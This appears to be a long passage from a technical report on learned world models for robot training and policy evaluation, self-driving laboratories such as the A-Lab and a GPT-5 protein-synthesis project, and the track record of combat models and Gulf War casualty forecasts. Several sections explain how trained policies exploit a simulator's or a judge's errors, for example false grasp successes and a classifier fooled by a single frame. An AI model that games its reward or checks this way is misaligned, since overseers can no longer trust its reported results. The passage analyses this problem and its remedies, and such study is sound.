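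The hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes also exploited a simulator, but a programmer could have found and changed the rule that let them do this. A learned model has no such rule, and its errors are likely to be worst where it had little training data.

Robot training data contain few failures because people usually record demonstrations to show a robot how to do something. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamTrue* that a model trained mostly on successes may show an object rising with the gripper after the gripper has missed it. A policy that practised in such a model could learn that a careless grasp works as well as a careful one. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify the same shortage in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues guarded against a similar bias by training the part that predicts the next frame only on evenly sampled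 play, while giving the policy and the reward model extra examples of completed tasks.

Because collecting real failures is slow, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that the gripper might miss, and had the model generate video of the result. There was no real video for comparison, so people marked visible defects in about 45,000 generated videos. A second network learned to predict their judgements, and the researchers used its predictions as a reward to retrain the model. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the number with implausible interactions fell from 77 to 10. An existing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had 12, so other methods can achieve similar results. Because the second network learned only from visible defects, it can penalise a floating cup but not a grasp that looks natural and would have slipped in reality.

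### Making exploitation harder

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where they have seen many examples and to disagree where they have seen few, so their disagreement gives a rough warning of error. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts it from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r̂ is the average prediction, u is the disagreement and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that five models give an unusual grasp success rates of 90%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 20%. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is about 30 points, so with λ = 1 the grasp scores only 30%. A familiar grasp that all five models put at 50% scores 50%, and the policy learns that one instead.

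This doesn't help with mistakes the models share. If the recordings contain no missed grasps, all five models may confidently predict success. Pessimism also discourages discoveries, because even a better strategy will look uncertain at first if it is new. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play makes the same tradeoff.

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. The program can start from many different recorded states, simulate a few steps from each instead of a whole game, and use a value function to estimate the remaining reward. In the earlier example, a 10-step rollout kept the worst-case error to about 0.5%. But the value function is also learned, and shortening the rollout does not reduce its errors.

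The most dependable remedy for policies that exploit a model's errors is fresh real data. When such a policy runs in the real world, the exploit fails, and the recorded failure provides data for correcting the error. Dyna updates its model this way after every step, but Dreamer 4 could not because it learned from a fixed dataset.

Davies and colleagues found little sign of exploitation. After training, the policy's success rate was 71.9% in their model and 73.2% in the physics simulator. But training lasted only 200 rounds, and a longer run would give the policy more opportunity to find errors in the model. The reward also came from an image classifier that counted an attempt as a success if any single frame looked successful, which a policy might learn to exploit.

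### Testing policies inside a world model

Researchers can also save time by using world models to test policies trained elsewhere. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation on real robots in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work.

Jeon and colleagues compared their world model with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots. They started the model from the opening camera images of those trials and let eight policies act inside it for 30 simulated seconds at a time. A language model, GPT-4o, then scored the progress in each video from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 rollouts, the policies' scores correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989. The test took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Scoring only success or failure gave a less accurate ranking, because an object that vanished from the video could make a competent policy fail.

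The researchers also edited the images to place the robots in settings such as a spacecraft and a mine, and the scores still correlated at 0.970 with the original leaderboard. This shows that the ranking barely changed, but nobody tested real robots in those settings to check whether it was right.

Davies and colleagues ran a similar test, estimating success rates for eight versions of one policy. The estimates ranked the versions correctly and had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference rates, which again came from the LIBERO simulator. A high correlation was easier to achieve because the versions differed widely, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%. Correlation alone also doesn't show that estimates are accurate, since estimates that were all half the true rate would have a correlation of 1. These were fairly accurate, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

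Neither test measured whether the policies failed in the same way inside the model as outside it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (October 2026) examined this for seven other world models in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same policies from the same starting points in each model and in a reference environment, and experts labelled every failure.

| Study | Reference | What the researchers compared | Result |
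|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots | Task progress of eight policies | Correlation of 0.989 |
| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | Success rates of eight policies | Correlation of 0.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RoboTwin simulator | How often each type of failure occurred, seven models | Average errors of 16 to 34 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | The same, six models | Average errors of 27 to 38 points |
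| Zhang and colleagues | Real G1 humanoid robot | The same, six models, two tasks | Average errors of 9 to 24 points |

The failures were in planning, such as going for the wrong object, and in execution, such as dropping the right one. Some variation is unavoidable, but a second run of RoboTwin differed from the first by only about 6 points.

The models were worse at predicting where in a task a policy would fail. In one RoboTwin task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of attempts, but the model DreamDojo predicted 6%, with most failures happening later, when the robot put a block down. An engineer who relied on the model would have worked on placing blocks rather than grasping them. Across all tasks, the model whose success rates best matched RoboTwin's had a correlation of 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies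 failed.

Zhang and colleagues also looked, only in the two simulators, for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In RoboTwin, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models underestimated the size of the change in 95% of cases. This makes a policy look more robust than it is, which is dangerous when deciding whether a robot is ready to work around people.

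These findings are compatible with the correlations near 0.99. The seven models did not include RoboWorld's or PrimeSim's. Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations within single tasks, while RoboWorld's scores were averaged over many tasks and places, so many errors could cancel out. A world model may therefore be good enough for choosing between policies but not for working out what is wrong with them. Getting the details right probably matters more for training, because a policy improves by learning which actions lead to failure. But nobody has yet shown that training with models that reproduce failures more faithfully leads to better policies.

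The choice of measure matters too. Ma and colleagues had people compare the outcomes of generated rollouts with real robot runs, then checked which automatic measures of video quality agreed with the human scores. Two measures of visual stability tended to be higher when the human scores were lower. A model can get an excellent stability score by generating a video in which nothing moves.

### World models as intermediaries

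Yang proposes placing a world model between agents and the real world wherever real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. Agents would practice mostly in the model and act in the real world only occasionally, to collect data and test what they had learned. This data would improve both the model and the agents. Dyna used the same cycle, but usually for one task at a time. Yang wants a general model that covers many tasks, arguing that the same physical laws apply to all of them.

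The model can score the current policy immediately, which would ease the problem of results that arrive months late and apply to an old policy. It would also let an agent learn to use a computer without risking anyone's money or private files. Yang suggests that the model should also predict how long each action would take, so that an agent could try quick options before committing to one that takes hours.

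Learned world models need enough real data, with at least some record of which actions led to which outcomes, and the data must include failures and unusual choices. New data must also arrive quickly enough to correct the model before a policy has exploited its errors for long. Robotics comes fairly close to meeting these requirements, although even its large datasets contain few failures. AI weather models have decades of measurements to learn from.

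A world model for industrial policy would have perhaps a few hundred national cases to learn from. These cases are also hard to learn from because governments don't choose policies at random. If countries tend to subsidise industries that are already growing, a model trained on the historical record may predict that subsidies cause growth even if they have no effect. An agent trained in that model would learn to subsidise everything, and it could be ten years before the mistake showed up in real data. Language models that simulate firms and voters could supply more cases, but these would not be new observations of a real economy.

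Chemistry and materials science are in a better position because researchers can choose and run experiments whose outcomes the model predicts with low confidence. How fast the model improves then depends on how many experiments a laboratory can complete and how reliably it can interpret the results.

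## Automated laboratories

In an *automated laboratory*, often called a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and a program chooses which ones to run next. The results come from real materials and cells, so they can include effects that no simulator's author thought of. But materials take time to react and cells take time to grow, and software often has to interpret the measurements.

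### The experimental loop

The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik describes such a laboratory, in the National Academies' *Autonomous Materials Discovery and Optimization* (2023), as a machine that analyses samples it has already made to decide what to make next. It works in a cycle:

1. A program proposes an experiment, such as a recipe for a catalyst.
2. Robots mix, heat or incubate the ingredients.
3. Instruments measure the product, and software turns the readings into a score.
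4. The program updates its predictions and proposes the next experiment.

The choice in the last step matters because there are usually too many possible experiments to run them all. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more interpretable* (2026) describes a laboratory that searched for catalysts by varying 12 features of a recipe. It tested about 1,200 recipes in roughly 3,000 hours. With only three settings for each feature, there would be 531,441 possible recipes, and testing them all at that pace would take about 150 years.

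### Choosing the next experiment

The usual method is *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model, often a *Gaussian process*, predicts the result of every untested recipe and gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so the uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has tested and large elsewhere. A second formula then scores how useful each experiment would be. A common choice is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

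EI = (μ − b) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z),  where z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose that the best yield so far is 60% and that the program can choose among three recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
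|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a small change to the best recipe | 62% | 2 points | 84% | 2.2 points |
| B: a new ingredient | 55% | 15 points | 37% | 3.8 points |
| C: a new and unpromising ingredient | 40% | 15 points | 9% | 0.6 points |

Recipe A would probably beat the record, but only slightly. The program picks B, which probably won't beat the record but could beat it by a lot. If B yields 50%, the uncertainty around B shrinks and the program tries A next. If B yields 72%, A is no longer worth testing, and the program tries recipes similar to B. The formula therefore balances *exploration* of unfamiliar recipes against *exploitation* of good ones, much as AlphaZero's search does with moves.

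### Real dynamics and an automated judge

An automated laboratory runs real experiments, so it does not need to approximate the dynamics, and an optimiser has no simulation errors to exploit. The optimiser can still exploit errors in how results are judged, because the instrument or the program that interprets its readings can be wrong. For example, if a laboratory measures a glowing protein by its brightness, an optimiser might choose an ingredient that glows by itself.

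The results of yeast growth experiments are fairly simple to judge, because a growing culture turns cloudy and a sensor can measure the cloudiness. The computer scientist Ross King used yeast for his first robot scientist, Adam. In 2009, King's team reported that Adam had identified genes encoding several yeast enzymes whose genes were previously unknown. Adam could start more than 1,000 growth experiments a day, although each one took up to five days. King's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs, using the results for some compounds to choose which others to test.

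*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes Eve's successor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. King's group added large language models and automated reasoning to Eve and supplied information about the yeast's genome and metabolism and about earlier studies. The new system picks questions, recommends experiments to answer them and revises its hypotheses based on the results. King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to take over routine cycles of testing, while people decide what is worth studying and what the findings mean.

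### The A-Lab

The results from the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, are much harder to interpret. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. They knew of no earlier reports of synthesis for 52 of these compounds.

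For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm called ARROWS3 chose new recipes to try. Unlike ordinary Bayesian optimisation, ARROWS3 uses chemical knowledge. It records which pairs of substances react and what they form, then uses calculated energies to avoid routes that get stuck at a stable intermediate product. For one calcium iron phosphate, this raised the yield by about 70%.

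In 17 days, the A-Lab tested 355 recipes and reported making 41 of the 58 targets. The initial recipes produced 35 of the 41, so the loop contributed less than the total suggests. Its algorithm, ARROWS3, found recipes for the other six and improved the yield of three more targets. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 failed targets. The researchers made two of these by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which brought the total to 43.

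The dispute that followed was about the judge. X-rays scattered by a powder form a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software identified compounds from these peaks, then checked the match by *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, redid the analysis. Of the 43 compounds, the A-Lab's team had classed 36 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of these. Some had more than one:

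- In 24 cases, nothing showed that the product was the predicted compound rather than a known, less orderly version of it.
- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly.
- In eight cases, the team had fitted a different structure from the one originally predicted.
- In three cases, the team had identified the compound correctly, but other chemists had already reported it.

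The most common problem concerns *disorder*. In an ordered crystal with two metals, each metal has its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a disordered crystal, the two metals share the same positions at random. Disorder is hard to calculate, and the predicted compounds were all ordered. The ordering in one target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced extra peaks in the measured pattern. The pattern lacked them and closely matched a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

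Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They also argued that its analysis looked for signs of the target without ruling out known compounds that could explain the same pattern. Such errors do extra damage in a closed loop because the A-Lab stops working on a target once its software reports success, even if that report is wrong. A misidentified product can also give ARROWS3 wrong information about which substances react.

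Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted further data to support the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 reported successes and finding four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. The team also removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. This leaves 36 successes among 57 targets, or 63%.

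These counts probably differ so widely from the critics' because they measure different things. Leeman and colleagues examined whether the evidence showed that the A-Lab had made a previously unknown crystal. The correction drops the claim of novelty and assesses whether the platform was right about what it had made. On the corrected figures, the A-Lab is quite good at making compounds from a list, but the experiment is no longer evidence that it can discover new ones.

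Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills overnight, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed.

### GPT-5 and protein production

Language models have begun to replace special-purpose algorithms for choosing experiments in automated laboratories. The largest published example is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that automated laboratories can speed it up.

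Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for the cheapest recipes for making a green fluorescent protein. GPT-5 designed experiments on plates with 384 tiny wells, and software rejected any design that broke the rules or that Ginkgo's robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

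After six rounds, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe. It also made 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 suggested several useful ingredients before the researchers showed it the paper that described the earlier record.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The standard reaction in the new project contained fixed, smaller amounts of both, which by a rough calculation accounts for 40% to 50% of the saving. The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, after the researchers had improved the extract and the DNA and had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper on the earlier record. They did not run Bayesian optimisation on the same robots for comparison.

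In the project's first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and graded GPT-5's designs before the robots tested them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling after the grading stopped. The researchers could not establish that the grades helped, which is a reason to be careful about using language models as substitutes for experiments.

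Even real measurements can be a poor guide to what researchers want to know. Protein production depends on oxygen, and the small wells let in less than larger tubes do. The recipe with the lowest cost in tubes produced 3.04 grams per litre in them but only 0.29 in the small wells. Another recipe matched it in tubes and produced 0.72 in the wells. A program given only the well measurements would have rated the second recipe far higher. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, they could detect nine, and only six showed up clearly on a standard gel test.

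Noise is another problem when a laboratory picks the best of many results. Repeated measurements of the same recipe typically varied by 17%, so an average of four measurements would vary by about 8.5%. If all 29,527 recipes in the six rounds had been equally good, the top result would have been about a third above average by chance. Smith and colleagues guarded against this by retesting the leading recipes in larger containers.

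### Protein designs that fail in the laboratory

Protein design shows why experiments are still necessary even when computer models are good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports tests of small proteins designed to bind particular targets. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a 19% success rate, though in a separate experiment.

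About 89% of the designs therefore failed even though a program had selected them as promising. An agent that practised only against such programs would get many false successes. Success rates were higher when the model changed existing antibodies, which is easier because the starting molecule already works. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 bound their targets, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies.

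Anthropic ran a similar test of its Claude models. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports working designs for 14 of 15 targets. By the same measure, which is based on targets rather than individual designs, OpenAI's model succeeded on five of five.

### How much feedback robots add

The three laboratories with published totals differ greatly in speed:

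| Laboratory | Recipes tested | Recipes per day | Work that people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst laboratory (Research POP) | About 1,200 in 3,000 hours | About 10 | Checked promising recipes by hand |
| A-Lab (Szymanski and colleagues) | 355 in 17 days | 21 | Chose targets, reprocessed failed samples, later rechecked the X-ray analysis |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo (Smith and colleagues) | 36,000 in six months | About 200 | Loaded materials, wrote the robots' instructions, improved the extract and DNA, ran the tube tests |

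Ginkgo's laboratory is fast partly because it works with drops of liquid, while the A-Lab has to grind and bake several grams of powder. Small volumes also keep costs down. At the paper's prices, the ingredients for one well of the cheapest recipe cost about 3 cents, excluding plates, pipette tips and robot time. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and other supplies, rather than staff, are the main cost of experiments in such laboratories.

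Only two of the 480 plates (0.4%) that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds had serious flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. This rate isn't comparable with the A-Lab's errors, because a misidentified crystal is harder to notice than a plate that produces no protein.

Testing 36,000 recipes is a very large number by the standards of ordinary laboratory work, but a program running one-minute software tests would produce as many results in 25 days. AlphaZero played more than a thousand times as many games to learn chess. Smith and colleagues suggest that their method could generate enough data for reinforcement learning. In this project, however, GPT-5 only read the results, and its weights did not change.

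People also have to build the laboratory, and its equipment limits which questions it can study, which is a weakness in the tasks rather than in the dynamics or the judge. Attwood (2026), in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, reports that combining liquid handling with high-temperature furnaces was a major challenge for a team working on heat-resistant coatings. Chemistry World compares the resulting bias towards easily automated chemistry to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is best there.

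A team led from the University of Toronto is trying to automate some of this engineering. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) describes how the team's AI agents use photographs and equipment details to build a simulated copy of a laboratory, then practise there before controlling the real robots. In one demonstration, the agents wrote a 236-step program for mixing the ingredients of light-emitting nanocrystals. A robot arm then moved the samples between machines that sealed and measured them. The simulated copy wasn't accurate enough for the finest movements, so the robot corrected them using cameras and force sensors. The system still needs human supervision, and the demonstration was not an attempt to find a new material.

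### What automation does not shorten

Faster experiments are valuable partly because AI has made the earlier stages of research easier. When software can suggest hypotheses and designs faster than laboratories can try them, testing and checking become the bottleneck. In a September 2026 talk at the Acceleration Consortium, Artem Mishchenko of Google DeepMind said the main bottleneck for materials is the step from digital discovery to physical reality.

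Robots remove the time that experiments spend waiting for people, and they can run many experiments at once, but they don't speed up the underlying process. If a reaction takes a day, a thousand furnaces can produce a thousand results a day, but each result still takes a day. This matters because the program that chooses the recipes learns between rounds. If it has to choose a thousand recipes at the same time, it can't use the result of one to choose another.

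For Ginkgo, the reaction itself was not the main limit. Twenty-hour reactions would have allowed more than 200 successive rounds in six months, and the project completed six. But other processes are much slower:

- **Cell growth.** Bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, but many human cells take about a day. An experiment that needs ten rounds of division then takes ten days.
- **Ageing.** Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. Engineers can age some materials faster by heating them, but the result is useful only if heat causes the same kind of damage as years of normal use.
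- **Clinical outcomes.** A trial that measures five-year survival needs at least five years. Ten years allow at most two such trials in succession, however many patients take part.

Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of the final outcome. This gives faster feedback but changes the measure of success, and a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Only long trials can show how well the early sign predicts survival.

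Studying rare events requires many observations as well as time. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case. A trial of that size would include three cases on average, which is too few to estimate the risk accurately. A robot can test the drug on millions of cell samples, but this helps only if the reaction also occurs in isolated cells.

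## The predictive record of wargames and combat models

Armed forces cannot run a trial war, so for about two centuries they have relied on games and, more recently, on equations and computer models. Some of these produced forecasts shortly before a real war, and those forecasts can be checked against what happened.

### Games and computed models

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) use the term "war game" only for games and simulations in which people make some or all of the key decisions. Typically, opposing teams give orders and an umpire decides what happens, using dice, tables or a computer. In a *closed simulation*, the user enters the forces and the computer calculates the whole battle. Some models can run either with players or with a program making the players' decisions.

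Wargames with human players and closed simulations tend to have different weaknesses. In a wargame, a human opponent can do something the designer never thought of, but what happens after each move depends on the umpire, and another umpire might rule differently. A closed simulation applies the same rules every time and can run thousands of times, but its simulated enemy can do only what the programmer allowed.

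### Lanchester's square law

The best-known combat model is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side. Each soldier in A disables opponents at a rate a, and each soldier in B at a rate b, so

dA/dt = −bB,  dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. A side's strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, which is why the result is called the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 700 equally good ones to the finish, the larger side has √(1,000² − 700²), or about 714, left. If each soldier on the smaller side is twice as effective, the larger side still wins but has only √(1,000² − 2 × 700²), or about 141, left.

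Lanchester also described a *linear law* for fighting that consists of separate duels. Under this law, aA − bB stays constant, and a numerical advantage helps much less. The table shows which side wins under each law.

| Effectiveness of the smaller side's soldiers | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger side, 714 left | Larger side, 300 left |
| 1.5 times | Larger side, 515 left | Smaller side, 33 left |
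| 2 times | Larger side, 141 left | Smaller side, 200 left |
| 2.1 times | Smaller side, 118 left | Smaller side, 224 left |

Under the square law, a 5% change in effectiveness, from 2 to 2.1, reverses the result. Choosing the wrong law can reverse it too. Hughes (2012) says in *Prediction* that Lanchester chose the wrong law for air combat, the case Lanchester had in mind. Air battles were mostly dogfights and ambushes, and the linear law fitted them better through the Second World War. During the Battle of Britain, commanders argued over whether to mass their fighters or get them into the air early, in good positions for one-on-one combat. A policy trained in a square-law simulator would have learned to mass the fighters.

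Effectiveness is also very hard to measure in peacetime. Before the First World War, the Royal Navy expected about 30% of its big guns' shots to hit, but at Jutland, in 1916, about 3.5% did. Hughes also cites the British analyst David Rowland, who compared exercises using harmless lasers with similar battles in the Second World War. The exercises overestimated casualty rates by a factor of two for tanks, three for artillery duels and seven for infantry. Because these errors differ by weapon, a model based on exercises would overrate an army that relied on infantry against one that relied on tanks. The equations would still predict the right winner if both sides' rates were wrong by the same factor.

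### The 1991 Gulf War forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The US-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991 and attacked on the ground 38 days later, on 24 February. The ground attack lasted 100 hours.

The casualty forecasts had been much higher. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called the expectation of thousands of dead and wounded "almost universal". Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) reports that Third Army, the headquarters planning the ground war, forecast up to 20,000 American casualties in the first five days. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) attributes that figure to the Army's Personnel Command instead. It also describes several public forecasts by academics.

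Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel and military historian, made the best-known model-based forecast. His Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model scores each weapon for lethality, adds up each side's scores and adjusts the totals for circumstances such as terrain and surprise. It also multiplies them by a factor for how well the troops fight, which covers leadership, training and morale. It then estimates casualties and rates of advance from the ratio of the two totals and patterns in historical battles.

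| Forecast | Period covered | US killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Army planners, February 1991 | First five days of ground combat | 20,000 |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Ground attack of about 20 days | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | Ground attack of 15 to 21 days | 3,000 to 16,000 |
| Dupuy, January 1991, according to Anderson | War of 30 to 42 days | 3,337 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | A week or less | Fewer than 1,000 killed; no total |

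Anderson compares Third Army's and Dupuy's figures with an actual total of 519 casualties in the ground war, 102 killed and 417 wounded. GulfLINK, an official US site, however, lists 147 battle deaths and 467 wounded for the whole war, or 614 casualties. Dupuy (1991), in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts*, estimated that 95 were killed and 368 wounded in the ground war, which adds up to 463, although the report prints the total as 423. The same report gives 417 as Dupuy's own recalculated estimate of the wounded, so Anderson's identical figure for the actual number may be a copying error.

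None of this reduces the error in Third Army's forecast, which covered about the same length of ground fighting as the actual figure of 519 and was 39 times too high. Dupuy's forecast of 3,337 also covered the air campaign, so it should be compared with the actual total of 614, which makes it 5.4 times too high. It isn't clear that 3,337 is the right number to test. Dupuy's forecast for his preferred scenario was 5,759, more than nine times the actual total. According to Anderson, he had told Congress in testimony that casualties would not exceed 2,000.

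Anderson also reports a version of Dupuy's forecast adjusted to five days, which gives 540 casualties, 4% above 519. The adjusted figure is not a fair test of the forecast, because nobody knew beforehand that the ground war would last five days, and Dupuy had expected 10 to 14. It is also close to a five-day share of the 3,337 spread evenly over a month, though Dupuy did not expect an even spread. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his scenarios, including 380 casualties for a ten-day air campaign and more than 10,000 if a frontal ground assault were added.

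Dupuy gave his scenarios a margin of error of 50% either way. The lowest figure for any scenario with a ground attack was 1,451, more than twice the actual total. Dupuy still did better than the official planners and probably better than most of the academics. But Mearsheimer, who used no mathematical model, correctly expected a ground war of a week or less with fewer than 1,000 dead, though that was a loose upper limit.

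### Why the forecasts were too high

The Army's planning tables left out the enemy almost entirely. One table that Anderson reproduces gives a division's daily losses by type of operation. A division attacking a fortified zone loses 6.3% of its soldiers in battle on the first day and 3.2% on each later day, whoever is defending. At those rates, a division of 16,000 would lose about 3,000 in five days, and seven such divisions would lose just over 20,000, though the planners may have reached their figure some other way.

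Dupuy's model included the enemy but overstated its size. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) explains that he assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops, based on public reports. A later US Air Force survey put the number at 336,000 before the bombing and no more than 220,000 by the time of the ground attack. Dupuy also concluded afterwards that he had underestimated the air campaign, the effect of surprise and the coalition's advantage in fighting quality. When he corrected these inputs, the model gave 496 casualties for the ground war, so it could produce roughly the right answer once the correct inputs were known.

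Even after the war, experts disagreed about what had caused the low losses. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, points out that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and that many of their crews fought back. US Marines in 1960s tanks suffered fewer tank losses than Army units with the latest ones. Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes let the coalition's new weapons work as well as they did on test ranges, and that losses against a more skilful army could have reached the pre-war forecasts. Part of his evidence comes from refighting one tank battle in a detailed simulation with some conditions changed. If Biddle is right, the forecasters' main error was overestimating how well the Iraqi army would fight, and the same models might have forecast losses against a better army quite well, but a single war is not enough evidence to settle this.

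The forecasts also affected the war itself. The early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and Marines. Partly because of concern about casualties, the Bush administration approved a larger force and a flanking attack, so nobody can know how many casualties the frontal attack would have caused. The overestimates also led the Army Reserve to call up all or part of its 24 augmentation hospitals to prepare 10,000 beds.

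### Bosnia and Iraq

Dupuy's successors at the institute made two more forecasts that later events could test. In November 1995, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked how many Americans might die in a year of peacekeeping in Bosnia. An Army office had told their planners that no method existed for estimating casualties in such operations. The institute combined its model with data from 90 earlier peacekeeping and counterinsurgency operations. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting U.S. Casualties in Bosnia* (2016) says the institute gave a 50% chance of fewer than 17 deaths from all causes and a 90% chance of fewer than 25.

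Six Americans died, none of them in combat. The total is consistent with the forecast, but so is any number from 0 to 16. The forecast of 17 deaths included 12 in combat, so it was wrong about the main danger.

The second forecast concerned the insurgency in Iraq. By December 2004, after 21 months, 1,335 Americans had died. The Dupuy Institute compared the conflict with 28 earlier insurgencies and predicted that it would last about ten years and that 5,000 to 10,000 Americans would die. According to its *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016), the total had reached 4,485 when US forces left in December 2011, after 105 months.

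This forecast was much better than one by an official who, the institute recalls, expected fewer than 2,000 deaths and a withdrawal within a couple of years. But deaths had been running at about 64 a month, and continuing that rate for 105 months would have given about 6,700, also inside the institute's range. The institute's method was most useful for predicting how long the war would last.

The Dupuy Institute likes to say that it has been right three times out of three. In a post collected with *The Sad Story Of The Captured Iraqi DESERT STORM Documents*, it calculates that three successes in a row would happen 12.5% of the time if each forecast had a 50% chance of being right, and 4% of the time if each had a one-in-three chance. The calculation counts all three forecasts as successes, but all three were too high: losses in the Gulf fell below the forecast range, the total for Iraq was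 just under its range, and deaths in Bosnia were about a third of the middle estimate.

### Testing models on old battles

Past battles offer many more tests than three. Dupuy (1990), in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, argued that only past battles can validate a combat model, because no exercise can reproduce the fear of being killed. He proposed that a model should pick the winner in about four battles out of five, and that its casualty estimates, averaged over five battles, should be within a factor of 1.5 of the real figure.

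Dupuy described what could happen without such a standard. In the early 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters tested a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of Western Europe in 1940. Germany had defeated France within weeks, but in the model the Allies advanced to the Rhine. When the analysts adjusted the model and ran it again, the Allies reached Berlin, and the analysts concluded that the example was out of date.

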